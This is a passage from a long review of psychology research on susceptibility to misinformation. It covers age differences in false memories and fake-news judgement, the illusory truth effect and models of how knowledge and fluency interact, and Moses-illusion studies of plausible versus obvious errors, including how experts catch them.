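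Guo, Peng and Zhu (2025), in *Age Differences in False Memories Induced by Misinformation*, show in more detail how suggestions affect the two age groups. They tested 30 students in Beijing aged 18 to 25 and 30 residents of nearby communities aged 64 to 76. Participants looked at picture sequences of six events, including a theft and a robbery. An hour later, they read accounts of the same events. The experimenters said the accounts came from another participant and didn't warn that they might be wrong.

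In one sequence, a girl put three cups of tea on a tray next to an ashtray, but the written account mentioned a coaster instead. Other participants saw the coaster and read about the ashtray, so the results did not depend on which object was easier to remember. Participants then chose among the object in the picture, the object in the account and a new object, such as a knife. The table gives their average choices for the 96 details that the accounts changed.

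| Choice on the memory test | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Detail from the pictures | 57% | 36% |
| False detail from the account | 36% | 52% |
| Detail from neither | 7% | 13% |

The older adults chose the false detail more often than the one they had seen, while the younger adults did the opposite. Part of this gap could reflect older adults' generally weaker memory, since someone who has forgotten a picture must guess. To account for this, Guo and colleagues also tested details that the accounts had not changed. Younger adults chose each wrong option for these details 13% of the time on average, and older adults 16%. With these rates subtracted, the false accounts added 23 percentage points to the errors of younger adults and 36 points to those of older adults, so forgetting alone does not explain the difference.

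A second test showed participants the original picture next to the altered one. This helped both groups correct some of their mistakes, but older adults still chose the false version more often than younger adults did. Participants were also less likely to be misled about details that attracted more attention in the pictures, though this benefit was smaller for older adults.

The results may differ from those of the story experiments because the correct answer comes from a different source. A reader who doubts that Saturn is the largest planet can draw on decades of hearing about Jupiter. A witness trying to recall whether a tray held an ashtray or a coaster has only the memory of one picture, and the later account contains a plausible, more recent alternative.

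Huan and colleagues discuss two theories of why this is harder for older people. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that memory for exact details declines more with age than memory for general meaning. An ashtray and a coaster both fit the general memory of a girl serving tea, so only the exact memory can rule one out. Activation-monitoring theory puts more weight on keeping track of where an idea came from. Under this theory, an older witness may remember the coaster clearly but fail to recognise that it came from the written account. Huan and colleagues treat the two theories as complementary.

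Older adults are not always more suggestible witnesses than younger adults. Guo and colleagues describe experiments that found no age difference, and one by Marche and colleagues in which the age group that reported more false memories depended on how well people had learned the event. Younger adults reported more after seeing it once, but older adults reported more when participants had watched it repeatedly until they could recall it perfectly. The 2026 meta-analysis gives the better estimate of the usual pattern, but its results also varied with the materials, the type of test and the delay before the test.

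*Reducing Suggestibility to Additive Versus Contradictory Misinformation in Younger and Older Adults* (2019) reports that both age groups are more likely to accept false details that were absent from the original event than false details that contradict it. Telling people to look for errors helps only with the contradictions. This is plausible because an added detail, unlike a contradiction, may not conflict with anything the witness remembers.

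Ordinary reading can involve either task. An experienced lawyer uses general knowledge to notice that a memo misstates a well-known rule. When the same lawyer compares a summary with a contract read an hour ago, they rely on memory of the contract's terms, much as a witness relies on memory of an event. Age and long experience could help with the first task without helping with the second.

### Judging whether news is true

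Readers of a news story did not witness the events, but they may know enough about the people and institutions involved to judge whether the report is plausible. Many commentators assume that older people are poor judges of news. *Aging in an Era of Fake News*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, notes that older adults shared the most fake news during the 2016 US election.

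People can share a story without believing it. The review argues that cognitive decline cannot fully explain the sharing, because older adults have decades of knowledge they can use to evaluate claims. Other possible reasons it gives include greater trust in other people, less concern for accuracy when communicating, and less experience with social media. Someone who fails to recognise an advertisement or a manipulated picture may still know a lot about the subject.

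Pehlivanoglu et al. (2023) tested judgement directly by asking younger and older adults to evaluate news articles early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some about the pandemic and some about everyday news. The two age groups were about equally good at distinguishing true news from false. The University of Florida (2022) presented the result as evidence that fake news fools older people no more often than younger ones. Within the older group, however, there were differences by age, which depended partly on reasoning ability, mood and how often people followed the news. An average for everyone over 60 can therefore hide differences between people in their sixties and people in their eighties.

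In both age groups, people who reasoned more analytically were better at detecting false articles about everyday news. The study used full articles, which give readers more to check than headlines do, so its results may not apply to people scrolling through a feed. The pandemic articles also concerned a new disease, so older readers had no long experience of it to draw on.

Kemp et al. (2024) showed younger and older adults fake news and then real news that corrected it. Seeing the fake news more often did not make either group's beliefs less accurate overall. It improved their memory for the corrections, although it also had some negative effects. The fake news in this study was later corrected, whereas readers in the story experiments received no correction. The two studies give little support to the idea that older adults are generally more gullible about news, but they don't show the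 clear advantage that older adults have with errors in stories.

### How the participants differed apart from age

Almost all of these experiments compare people of different ages at one time, rather than following the same people as they grow older. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from something other than ageing, and the groups often differed in several other ways.

In the first experiment on marginal knowledge by Umanath and colleagues, the older volunteers had more years of education than the students, by 2.6 standard deviations, and scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on vocabulary. Much of the education gap is unavoidable, because undergraduates have not finished their education. But the older volunteers were also well educated for their age group, and some took part at a college for older people. Older adults in general might know less and repeat more errors.

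In the eyewitness experiment in Beijing, the older adults had less education than the students, averaging 14.0 years against 16.8. The older group had more education in the experiment on general knowledge, so differences in education could exaggerate the contrast between the two kinds of task. When Guo and colleagues adjusted for years of education, the older adults still reported more false memories. Huan and colleagues found that education influenced the size of the age difference across studies.

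Volunteers also tend to be healthier than other people their age, and researchers often screen them, which makes the sample healthier still. Guo and colleagues screened the older participants for signs of cognitive impairment and excluded three who remembered too little of the unchanged details. This probably made the older group look less suggestible than older people in general. The effect of such screening is harder to predict in story experiments, because people with poor memory may forget the errors and so repeat fewer of them.

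Birth cohort matters because people born at different times learn different facts. *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, which researchers use to choose suitable questions, notes that general knowledge varies with demographic characteristics. The play *Our Town* dates from 1938, and people who were at school in the 1960s may be more likely than today's students to know who wrote it. A quiz about video games or recent musicians could favor the younger group. If older adults repeat fewer errors partly because the questions suit their generation, today's students may not show the same resistance when they are seventy.

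Comparing older adults with undergraduates is also a problem because students often take tests and may treat anything an experimenter gives them as material to learn. A student who reads a story in a laboratory may expect the later quiz to be about the story and answer from it, while an older volunteer may treat the quiz as a test of general knowledge. The students would then repeat more errors than the older adults without believing them any more firmly. Goring's younger participants were somewhat older than typical undergraduates, but Goring measured whether people noticed errors in questions, not whether they repeated errors from stories.

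## Repeated false statements and readers who know better

A student who writes "Saturn" on a quiz may not believe that Saturn is the largest planet. To measure belief more directly, psychologists ask people how true a statement seems. People judge a statement truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Knowledgeable readers often face repeated errors, as when a specialist sees the same mistake in several papers or an expert rater sees it in many AI answers to the same question.

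In a typical experiment, participants first read a list of true and false statements and do a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each statement is. Later they judge whether each statement in a longer list, which mixes the earlier statements with new ones, is true. The effect is the difference between their truth ratings for the repeated and the new statements.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with null results seemed to be missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which they class as small. The effect varied considerably between studies, and was 0.41 for trivia and other plain statements but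 0.17 for news headlines. Repetition did not reliably increase belief in false statements more or less than in true ones.

The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that they are easier to read and understand, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. *Heuristics for Truth Across the Lifespan*, a doctoral dissertation (Brashier, 2018), describes experiments that made statements easier to process without repeating them. People found statements truer in high-contrast print, and sayings truer when they rhymed. However, later attempts to change fluency through visual contrast have had mixed results.

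Relying on fluency is often sensible, because people hear the true version of a statement more often than any particular false one. A question about Argentina's capital, for example, has one correct answer, Buenos Aires, and many wrong ones. People can also unlearn the habit. When experimenters made most of the easily processed statements false, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

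### False statements that contradict known facts

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and two colleagues found that repeating false statements such as "A date is a dried plum" made them seem truer even to participants who knew that a dried plum is a prune. For decades, researchers had assumed that repetition could only sway people who were unsure of the answer. Most experiments therefore used obscure trivia, so hardly anyone had tested the assumption.

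General mental ability does not seem to protect people either. Warren (2019), in the British Psychological Society article *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true*, mentions a study in which people were susceptible to the effect of repetition whatever their cognitive profile.

The participants in the 2015 experiments were young adults. Older adults rely more on their own knowledge when a story contradicts it, and Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) asked in *Competing cues* whether they would also resist the effect of repetition. They concluded that older adults showed the effect only when they lacked knowledge about a claim.

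### How well knowledge protected the older group

Brashier describes the two experiments in full. The first compared 40 Duke University students with 45 people aged 66 to 82, and the second compared 42 students with 36 people aged 70 to 83. Participants first rated how interesting they found 100 statements. Half were false, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard" (it is the cheetah). They then rated the truth of these and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

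In the first experiment, participants gave truth ratings immediately afterward. In the second, they rated the statements for interest twice and gave truth ratings one to three days later. That experiment also included more new statements, because repetition has a stronger effect when repeated statements stand out from the rest.

At the end, participants took a knowledge check with three possible answers to each question: the correct one, the false one from the statement, and "don't know". The older adults answered 63% of the questions correctly in the first experiment and 52% in the second, against 40% and 37% for the students. Brashier then sorted the false statements for each participant by whether that person had shown they knew the fact, so a difference in how many facts the two groups knew could not by itself produce a difference in the results. The table gives the average truth ratings.

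| Experiment and age group | Known fact, repeated | Known fact, new | Unknown fact, repeated | Unknown fact, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, older | 2.72 | 2.62 | 4.00 | 3.69 |
| First, younger | 3.31 | 3.06 | 4.17 | 3.94 |
| Second, older | 2.28 | 2.14 | 3.85 | 3.57 |
| Second, younger | 3.12 | 2.77 | 4.15 | 3.89 |

Repetition raised both groups' ratings by roughly a quarter of a point when participants didn't know the fact. When they did know it, the students' ratings still rose by 0.25 and 0.35 points, but the older adults' ratings rose by only 0.10 and 0.14. Neither of the older adults' increases was statistically significant.

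This alone does not show that knowledge protected only the older group, because a result can be significant in one group and not in the other by chance, even if the groups are alike. In the first experiment, the students' increase for known facts also fell just short of significance (p = .052). The relevant test is the three-way interaction, which shows whether knowledge changed the effect of repetition more in one age group than in the other. It was barely significant in the second experiment (p = .048) and not significant in the first (p = .153).

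The two experiments agree better than these p-values suggest. In the first, the effect of repetition on older adults was 0.21 points smaller for known facts than for unknown ones, while the effect on students was 0.02 points larger. The age groups therefore differed by 0.23 points, and they differed by the same amount in the second experiment. The second experiment had about twice as many statements in each condition, so its measurements were more precise. Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that older adults use their knowledge better against repetition, though two samples of about 80 people leave a lot of room for error.

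The claim that older adults showed no effect at all for known facts is weaker. Combining the reported averages and test statistics from the two experiments gives an increase of about 0.12 points for older adults (95% confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.23), compared with about 0.31 for students. In a smaller experiment, 21 older adults, who answered only "true" or "false", accepted 30% of the repeated falsehoods about known facts and 26% of the new ones. Knowledge probably reduced the effect in older adults by more than half but did not remove it.

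The knowledge check came last, so it may have missed some facts that participants knew before reading the false statements. These figures may therefore understate the effect in both age groups.

Even the students did not come to believe the false statements about facts they knew. After repetition, their average ratings were still below 3.5, the middle of the scale. Across both groups, knowing the fact lowered the ratings by 1.0 points in the first experiment and 1.3 in the second, several times as much as repetition raised them. The title of the 2015 paper is therefore too strong if it is taken to mean that knowledge does not help.

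### Why older adults might use their knowledge more

Brashier offers two explanations for the older adults' resistance. They may have rehearsed their knowledge often and organised it well, as experts do, so they can retrieve it with little effort. They may also have a general habit of relying on their knowledge, perhaps to compensate for a weaker memory of recent events.

If well-rehearsed knowledge protects readers, a thirty-year-old chemist should resist repeated falsehoods about chemistry as well as an older adult resists those about general knowledge. If the protection comes from a habit that people develop with age, the young chemist may not have it yet. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the older participants could have had both the knowledge and the habit.

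Neither expertise nor age would help with claims outside a person's knowledge, and older adults can be more vulnerable to such claims. Brashier describes an experiment by Skurnik and colleagues in which participants read trivia statements labelled "false" either once or three times. After a delay, the extra repetitions helped young adults remember that the statements were false. They made older adults more likely to call the statements true, presumably because the statements still felt familiar after the labels had been forgotten.

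### Two models of how people judge a statement

Fazio and colleagues also compared two mathematical models of how people decide whether a statement is true. Both contain the same three probabilities. K is the chance that people use their knowledge, in which case they answer correctly. F is the chance that they rely on fluency, in which case they answer "true". G is the chance that they answer "true" when they guess.

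The models differ in the order of the steps. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and turn to fluency only if the search fails. They can therefore accept a false statement in two ways, both of which require the search to fail: they rely on fluency, or they don't and guess "true". Adding the probabilities of the two gives

(1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G.

In the fluency-first model, people turn to their knowledge only if they have not already relied on fluency. They accept a false statement if they rely on fluency, or if they don't, fail to use their knowledge and then guess "true". The probability is

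F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

Suppose a reader uses the relevant knowledge 90% of the time (K = 0.9), relies on the fluency of a repeated statement 20% of the time (F = 0.2) and guesses "true" half the time (G = 0.5). The probability that the reader accepts a repeated falsehood is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 in the knowledge-first model and 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, four times as high, in the fluency-first model. The table shows the effect of changing K, assuming F is zero for new statements.

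| Chance of using knowledge (K) | New falsehood, both models | Repeated falsehood, knowledge first | Repeated falsehood, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 6% | 24% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

In the knowledge-first model, a reader who always used the relevant knowledge when looking for it would never accept a repeated falsehood. In the fluency-first model, the same reader would still accept one in five, because they would judge those statements by fluency without looking for what they know. Expertise can't lower the error rate in this model below F, the probability of relying on fluency, unless it also makes people rely less on fluency.

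Another surprising consequence of the fluency-first model is that repetition harms knowledgeable readers more. It adds 20 percentage points to the error rate of someone with perfect knowledge, but only 10 to that of someone with no knowledge. The reader with no knowledge would have accepted half the false statements anyway, so repetition causes fewer additional errors. In the knowledge-first model, this increase shrinks as knowledge grows.

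### Why the data do not settle which model is right

The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data well, but the knowledge-first model did not. Fazio and colleagues took this as evidence that fluency can override knowledge. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) found two problems with the comparison.

In the knowledge-first model, once a reader's search of memory has failed, relying on fluency and guessing "true" produce the same answer, so the data cannot show how often each occurs. Schmidt and Heck solved this by setting F, the probability of relying on fluency, to zero for new statements.

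The second problem, which affects the conclusion, is that both models use the same value of K, the probability that people use their knowledge, for true and false statements. But how hard it is to reject a false statement depends on the wrong answer it gives. For example, it is harder to see that the Atlantic is not the largest ocean than to see that the Mediterranean is not. When Schmidt and Heck allowed K to differ between true and false statements, the knowledge-first model fitted the 2015 data well too. For well-known facts, K was 0.68 for true statements but only 0.26 for false ones, although the second estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.48).

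A gap in this direction makes sense if, as *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues, a true statement closely matches the fact in memory and so helps readers retrieve it. A false statement matches less well, and even readers who retrieve the fact must still notice the conflict. If this is right, how well specialists confirm correct statements is also a poor guide to how well they will reject incorrect ones.

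Schmidt and Heck then ran three experiments of their own, with 170, 208 and 240 German-speaking adults whose average age was about 50. Participants rated 36 statements for interest and then judged 72 as true or false. The experimenters told some participants that most of the 72 statements were true and others that most were false. This should change how people guess but not what they know, which gives more results to test the models against. In the second and third experiments, participants also earned money for correct judgements.

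The table gives the share of false statements about well-known facts that participants accepted as true.

| Experiment and stated share of true statements | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| First, 30% | 15% | 25% |
| First, 70% | 19% | 29% |
| Second, 30% | 17% | 21% |
| Second, 70% | 27% | 39% |
| Third, 25% | 19% | 25% |
| Third, 75% | 29% | 44% |

Schmidt and Heck found that repetition increased acceptance of false statements about well-known facts in all six groups, by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Paying people for accuracy did not prevent the increase. The average increase was almost the same for false statements about little-known facts. The facts counted as well-known because people in an earlier study had judged the statements with 89% accuracy. Schmidt and Heck did not check what each participant knew, so some who accepted a repeated falsehood may never have known the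 fact.

The fluency-first model fitted the answers in all three experiments. The knowledge-first model with equal K for true and false statements fitted only the first. The version with unequal K did better. Schmidt and Heck could not reject it in the second and third experiments at the strict 1% level they had chosen in advance, but they would have rejected it in both at the usual 5% level (p = .016 and .032). In an analysis that allowed for differences between individuals, the version with unequal K did better than the fluency-first model in the first two experiments and worse in the third.

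The knowledge-first model remains plausible because its estimates of K, the probability that participants use relevant knowledge, are low for these false statements, between 0.43 and 0.50. If participants failed to use that knowledge in at least half their judgements, repetition could often have swayed them without ever overriding it.

F is also hard to interpret in both models. In the second and third experiments, it was three to four times as high among participants who believed that most statements were true. But they were told this only after the first reading, so it could not have changed the fluency they gained from that reading. F may therefore include something more deliberate, such as a decision to trust familiar statements when most of the list is supposed to be true.

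*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* argues for the knowledge-first model over the fluency-first model. Its reanalysis of data from six earlier papers found that revised versions of the two models did about equally well, but two new experiments with 324 participants favoured knowledge first. In one, participants read a helpful or irrelevant hint before each statement. The fluency-first model fitted much worse than the knowledge-first model, but the knowledge-first model did not fit well either (p = .001). The helpful hints also did not reduce the effect of repetition, although that model predicts they should.

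Both models allow repetition to sway an expert, because K, the chance of using a fact while judging a statement, can be low even for someone who has known the fact for years. The models imply different remedies. Getting experts to retrieve what they know is enough if knowledge comes first, but if fluency comes first, they must also stop treating an easy, familiar statement as a true one.

Different people may also follow different models. Schmidt and Heck point out that the older adults' results in *Competing cues* fit the knowledge-first model, and suggest testing whether age predicts which model describes a person better. The small effect that remained among the older adults is consistent with the knowledge-first model, which predicts one whenever K is below 1.

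### Judging truth at first reading

Readers who rate how interesting a statement is have no reason to check whether it is true. In three further experiments, Brashier asked some participants to rate each statement's truth when they first saw it, while others rated its interest as usual. Immediately afterwards, everyone judged the truth of the repeated and new statements.

The first of these experiments tested 103 online participants with facts that most people were likely to know. Among those who had first rated how interesting the statements were, repeated falsehoods scored 2.85 and new ones 2.69 on the six-point scale. Among those who had first rated how true the statements were, the scores were 2.69 and 2.74, so the effect of repetition disappeared.

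This result had several possible explanations besides knowledge. Rating truth took people longer than rating interest (5.5 seconds against 4.2) and may have made them more suspicious in general. They may also have remembered their first answer and repeated it. Brashier therefore added little-known facts to the next experiment, because extra time or suspicion should protect people from errors about those facts too. Its 99 students gave their final answers as "true" or "false", which made it harder to copy an earlier rating.

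Among students who had first rated how interesting the statements were, repetition raised acceptance of falsehoods about well-known facts from 46% to 56%. Students who had first rated how true the statements were accepted 46% of new falsehoods and 43% of repeated ones. With little-known facts, repetition still raised acceptance in this second group, from 51% to 56%. We would expect this pattern if judging truth makes people retrieve what they know, but the three-way interaction was not significant (p = .133). Brashier classified the facts by how many people in an earlier survey knew them, which is a rough guide to what a given student knows.

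The last experiment checked what each of its 68 students knew, and this time the interaction was significant (p = .006). The table gives the students' average truth ratings for false statements.

| Task at first reading | Known fact, repeated | Known fact, new | Unknown fact, repeated | Unknown fact, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating interest | 2.95 | 2.66 | 4.07 | 3.93 |
| Rating truth | 2.32 | 2.44 | 4.02 | 3.87 |

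Judging truth thus protected students from repeated falsehoods only when they knew the fact. This resembles the story experiment in which students who pressed a key at each error later reproduced fewer errors. Based on a similar finding, Warren advises behaving like a fact-checker. This is encouraging for experts, because readers whose job is to check claims already judge truth at first reading. But the same experts may not do so while skimming papers or preparing a lecture.

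Other research also finds that judging a statement's truth at first exposure helps. Ye and colleagues put the illusory truth effect at 0.10 standard deviations when participants did this, against 0.42 when they did an irrelevant task and 0.47 when they only read or listened. But the protection seems to fade after about two days, so a reviewer who rejected a claim last month may find it more convincing when they see it again. Brashier's experiments cannot show whether this happens when people know the facts, because none included a delay.

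General warnings that some of the statements were false made no reliable difference in the meta-analysis. Studies that showed each statement for more than five seconds tended to find larger effects of repetition, although this result depended on how Ye and colleagues filled in missing data. Telling participants during the first phase which statements were false worked much better than general warnings. On average, they later rated those statements slightly less true than new ones. Telling people that a statement was false after they had read it worked well, but plain "false" labels had no reliable effect in the few studies that used them.

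### What is known about domain experts

Direct evidence on whether experts resist repeated errors in their own field is scarce. Arkes, Hackett and Boehm (1989) and Boehm (1994) had participants judge whether statements were true when they first read them, but Brashier notes that the statements were ambiguous, so participants had no relevant knowledge to apply. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues compared studies by material, instructions, delay and many other features, but not by the participants' expertise.

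Brashier suggests that experts may fall between younger and older adults, based on Cantor and Marsh's finding that history graduate students missed errors in their own field, though fewer than novices did. But the students had not read the false claim in each faulty question beforehand, so the finding provides little evidence of how repetition would have affected them.

When people judge which of two cities is larger, they usually pick the one they recognise. But in a 2003 experiment by Oppenheimer, which Brashier describes, residents of the San Francisco Bay Area chose invented cities, such as "Rio Del Sol", over small nearby ones, such as Milpitas. They did so because they knew that the nearby cities were small, and nobody had to remind them to use this knowledge.

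The residents knew that Milpitas was familiar because they lived near it, so they had good reason to ignore the familiarity. An expert who reads a false claim for the third time may lack this advantage, because they may not remember where they saw it before. The sports fans had the same difficulty with team logos from their own sport.

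## Plausible errors compared with obvious ones

A false statement can seem familiar even on first reading if it closely resembles a true one. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Song and Schwarz (2008, *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*) say that this error disappears when the question names Nixon instead of Moses. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025, *Moses illusions, fast and slow*) say only that people are much less likely to make the error with Nixon.

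How obvious a wrong name is depends on how badly it fits the sentence, not on the name itself. One faulty question by Beucler and colleagues asks what kind of tree Nixon, who later became president, allegedly chopped down. The correct name is Washington, but Nixon fits better here than in the question about the ark because he was also a president.

### A quick comparison, then a careful check

Psychologists explain why readers miss the error with Moses but notice it with Nixon by partial match, the idea that people accept a statement without checking each term if it is close enough to what they remember. Song and Schwarz considered Park and Reder's version of this idea the best-supported explanation of the illusion. In that version, the reader first quickly compares the question with what they remember about the ark. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from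 God involving water, so they overlap enough for the reader to go straight to the answer, "two". With Nixon the overlap is too small and something seems wrong. Only then does the reader inspect the question carefully and look for the false term.

A reader can therefore miss an error either by never becoming suspicious or by becoming suspicious but not knowing enough to find the fault. Expertise should help with both, but knowing the right term doesn't help if the quick comparison never prompts the reader to look for it.

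Readers can also miss an error because the wrong name resembles the right one. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a question about the line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept the question, although they know that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. He and the astronaut Neil Armstrong have mainly a surname in common. When the rest of the sentence was the same, substitutions based on similar names fooled people as often as Moses-type substitutions, which are based on similar meaning. Substitutions that combined both kinds of similarity fooled them more often. By the same logic, a specialist should find it especially hard to spot a mix-up between two drugs with similar names and similar uses.

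Song and Schwarz suspected that the quick comparison depends on a general feeling of familiarity, which easy reading can also produce. They gave 32 students one sound question and the Moses question, in either a clear font or a grey, script-like one. In the clear font, 15 of 17 students answered "two" to the Moses question, against 8 of 15 in the difficult font. Correct answers to the sound question also fell from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15, so the difficult font seems to have made students doubt their first answer whether or not it was right. In a second experiment, with 60 students, wrong answers to a question about Joshua and the whale (it should be Jonah) fell from 47% in the clear font to 23% in the difficult one. Each experiment used only one faulty question, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, an error is most likely to go unnoticed when it is close to the truth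 and easy to read, as it may be in a confidently worded AI answer.

### How much closeness matters

To measure the effect of closeness, Beucler and colleagues wrote two faulty versions of each of 20 trivia questions, one close to the correct question and one distant from it. The ark question named Moses in the close version and Goliath in the distant one. Another asked for the current dictator of South Korea in the close version and East Korea in the distant one. Twenty-five people rated how similar each version was to the correct question on a scale from 0 to 100. The close versions averaged 39 and the distant ones 23.

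The main experiment had 200 online participants. Half the questions were faulty, and each participant saw either only close errors or only distant ones. For half the questions, participants had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, which was meant to keep them from thinking the question over. The other questions had no time limit. The table shows the share of faulty questions participants correctly rejected.

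| Conditions for answering | Close errors (Moses) | Distant errors (Goliath) |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds, with a pattern to remember | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| Unlimited time | 30.1% | 47.2% |

Rushed participants rejected nearly as many distant errors as unhurried participants rejected close ones, so making an error more distant helped about as much as giving people time to think.

Even with unlimited time, participants failed to reject more than half of the distant errors. Some may not have known the correct facts, which the experiment did not check. But ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the failures, since people in an earlier study knew the relevant facts 83% of the time on average. The distant terms were also still related to the correct ones. Goliath, for example, is also a biblical figure, and more people would presumably have noticed a name like Nixon.

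Two earlier experiments by Beucler and colleagues tested whether the careful inspection described by Park and Reder has to be slow. Participants answered each question twice, first in a hurry while remembering a pattern, and then at leisure. In the first experiment, which had a five-second limit, they rejected 20% of the faulty questions at first and 36% after thinking. In the second, which had a four-second limit and a harder pattern, they rejected 13% and then 34%. When participants ended up rejecting a question, they had already rejected it on their first attempt in an average of 46% of cases in the first experiment and 28% in the second. Some people evidently see the fault at once, so careful inspection need not take long or require much effort.

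People who missed an error also seemed to sense that something was wrong. In the first experiment, their confidence in hurried wrong answers to faulty questions averaged 72%, compared with 90% for correct answers to sound questions. But 72% is probably still too high to make most readers stop. In two of the three experiments, people tended to be more confident in their wrong answers when the question fooled more participants. Readers may therefore have the least doubt about the errors they are most likely to miss, although the direct comparison between close and distant errors found almost no difference in confidence.

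### Plausible and far-fetched errors in stories

In *Pilgrims sailing the Titanic*, Hinze, Slaten and colleagues (2014) asked whether plausibility also affects which errors people repeat later. Houts (2021) describes the experiment in *Facts from Fiction*, a master's thesis that builds on this work. Participants read fictional stories with errors about facts that general-knowledge surveys had classed as easy or hard, then answered questions about those facts. For example, John Wilkes Booth assassinated Abraham Lincoln, but a plausible error named Lee Harvey Oswald, who shot President Kennedy, and an implausible one named Andrew Johnson, Lincoln's vice-president.

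After reading plausible errors, participants were less able to give the correct answers. They were less likely to repeat the implausible errors than the plausible ones. According to Houts, participants accepted the plausible errors almost as readily as true statements. Marsh and Yang cite the study as evidence that people tolerate fewer errors as the errors become more blatant.

Houts then ran a similar experiment and analysed the answers of 128 students. The students read 18 short stories, each ending with a statement about a fairly well-known fact. The statement was either true (the Pacific is the largest ocean), a "small lie" (the Atlantic is) or a "big lie" (the Red Sea is). On a later test, students repeated small lies significantly more often than big ones (p < .01).

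However, students gave about as many correct answers after a big lie as after a small one, and more after a true statement than after either. The big lies may have interfered with what students knew, or the true statements may have reminded them of the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it had no stories that left the fact out.

Houts also varied the two facts before the last one. In some stories both were true, while in others both were big lies, such as the Pilgrims sailing to America on the Titanic. The big lies made no significant difference to how often students repeated the final error, but they reduced correct answers by almost ten percentage points when the final fact was true. Obvious mistakes may therefore make readers less willing to rely on a text's true statements without protecting them from its subtler errors. The sample was smaller than the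 180 participants Houts had planned for, so the study may have missed a modest protective effect.

Even obvious errors can mislead readers. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) gave 28 students a 19-page story whose characters made claims such as "seat belts do not save lives". In a separate survey, students had chosen the correct version of these claims 92% of the time. Yet readers later made twice as many mistakes when judging a claim true or false if the story had presented the false version. The characters discussed each claim for up to six short paragraphs, which may have made it more persuasive than a passing mention would have. Mistakes fell substantially when readers had to correct the errors as they read.

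A plausible error may also be harder to remember as false after someone has pointed it out. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* describes a study by Vorms and colleagues in which participants learned whether statements were true or false. When a statement was plausible, they were better at remembering that it was true than that it was false. The pattern was reversed but weaker for implausible statements. This research concerns information new to people, so the problem may be smaller for an expert who already knows the correct fact.

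### Whether knowledge removes plausible errors or replaces them

An error that sounds plausible to a layperson may be obvious to a specialist. Consider three false statements about insulin, chosen here as an illustration and not taken from an experiment:

- The lungs make insulin.
- The alpha cells of the pancreas make insulin.
- Banting and Best shared the 1923 Nobel Prize for the discovery of insulin.

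Many laypeople would reject the claim that the lungs make insulin, because they associate insulin with the pancreas. They would have no reason to reject the claim that alpha cells in the pancreas make it. A medical student should reject that claim too, because beta cells make insulin and alpha cells make glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar.

A diabetes specialist could miss the error in the claim about the Nobel Prize. Banting shared the prize with Macleod, who ran the laboratory, while Best was the student who worked on the experiments. The specialist may know this but has seen the names "Banting and Best" together so often that the sentence looks right. A layperson would also accept it, but because they don't know who shared the prize.

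In these examples, the more readers know, the fewer errors seem plausible to them. But knowledge can also make some errors more plausible. The diabetes drug exenatide is a synthetic version of a hormone found in the saliva of the Gila monster, a venomous lizard. If a text said the hormone came from the Komodo dragon, a layperson might dismiss a diabetes drug from a lizard as nonsense. A specialist knows that such a drug exists and may not notice that the lizard is wrong.

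*Planting False Childhood Memories* gives some evidence that what people know can make a false claim more believable. In the study, 22 Jewish and 29 Catholic high school students heard descriptions of five events from when they were eight years old. Three events were true and two were false, one about a Jewish ritual and the other about a Catholic one. Seven Catholic students and no Jewish students remembered only the false Catholic event. Three Jewish students and one Catholic student remembered only the false Jewish event.

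The numbers are small, and a false memory of one's own childhood differs from a false belief about the world. The students may also have confused the false experiences with similar real ones. Still, like the baseball experts who thought they had read things they had only inferred, the students were more likely to accept something false when it fitted what they knew.

Knowledge probably makes fewer errors seem plausible overall, since Cantor and Marsh found that biology and history graduate students missed fewer errors in their own fields. But the study's questions included errors that could also fool novices, such as helium in water. Errors written to fool specialists, like the one about the Komodo dragon, might reduce or even reverse the experts' advantage.

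None of these experiments varied expertise and plausibility together, so the claim that experts miss mainly plausible errors is an inference from separate studies. Some show that experts miss errors in their own field, and others show that general readers miss or repeat plausible errors more often. The closest thing to a combined test comes from earlier story experiments, which, according to Houts, found that people accepted plausible errors more readily when the facts were hard than when they were easy. However, this finding compares different facts rather than experts and novices.

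A direct test would give biology and history graduate students errors from both fields, some close to the truth and some far from it. If partial match is the right explanation, expertise should help most with moderately plausible errors. Both groups should catch most of the blatant errors, and even experts should miss many of the ones closest to the truth.

### The errors that remain after expert review

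If experts catch obvious errors more often than plausible ones, their checking also has a selection effect, because it changes which errors later readers see. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a set of manuscripts contains 600 obvious errors and 400 plausible ones. Each expert catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the plausible ones, and the authors correct every error the experts find.

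| Stage | Obvious errors left | Plausible errors left | Plausible share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
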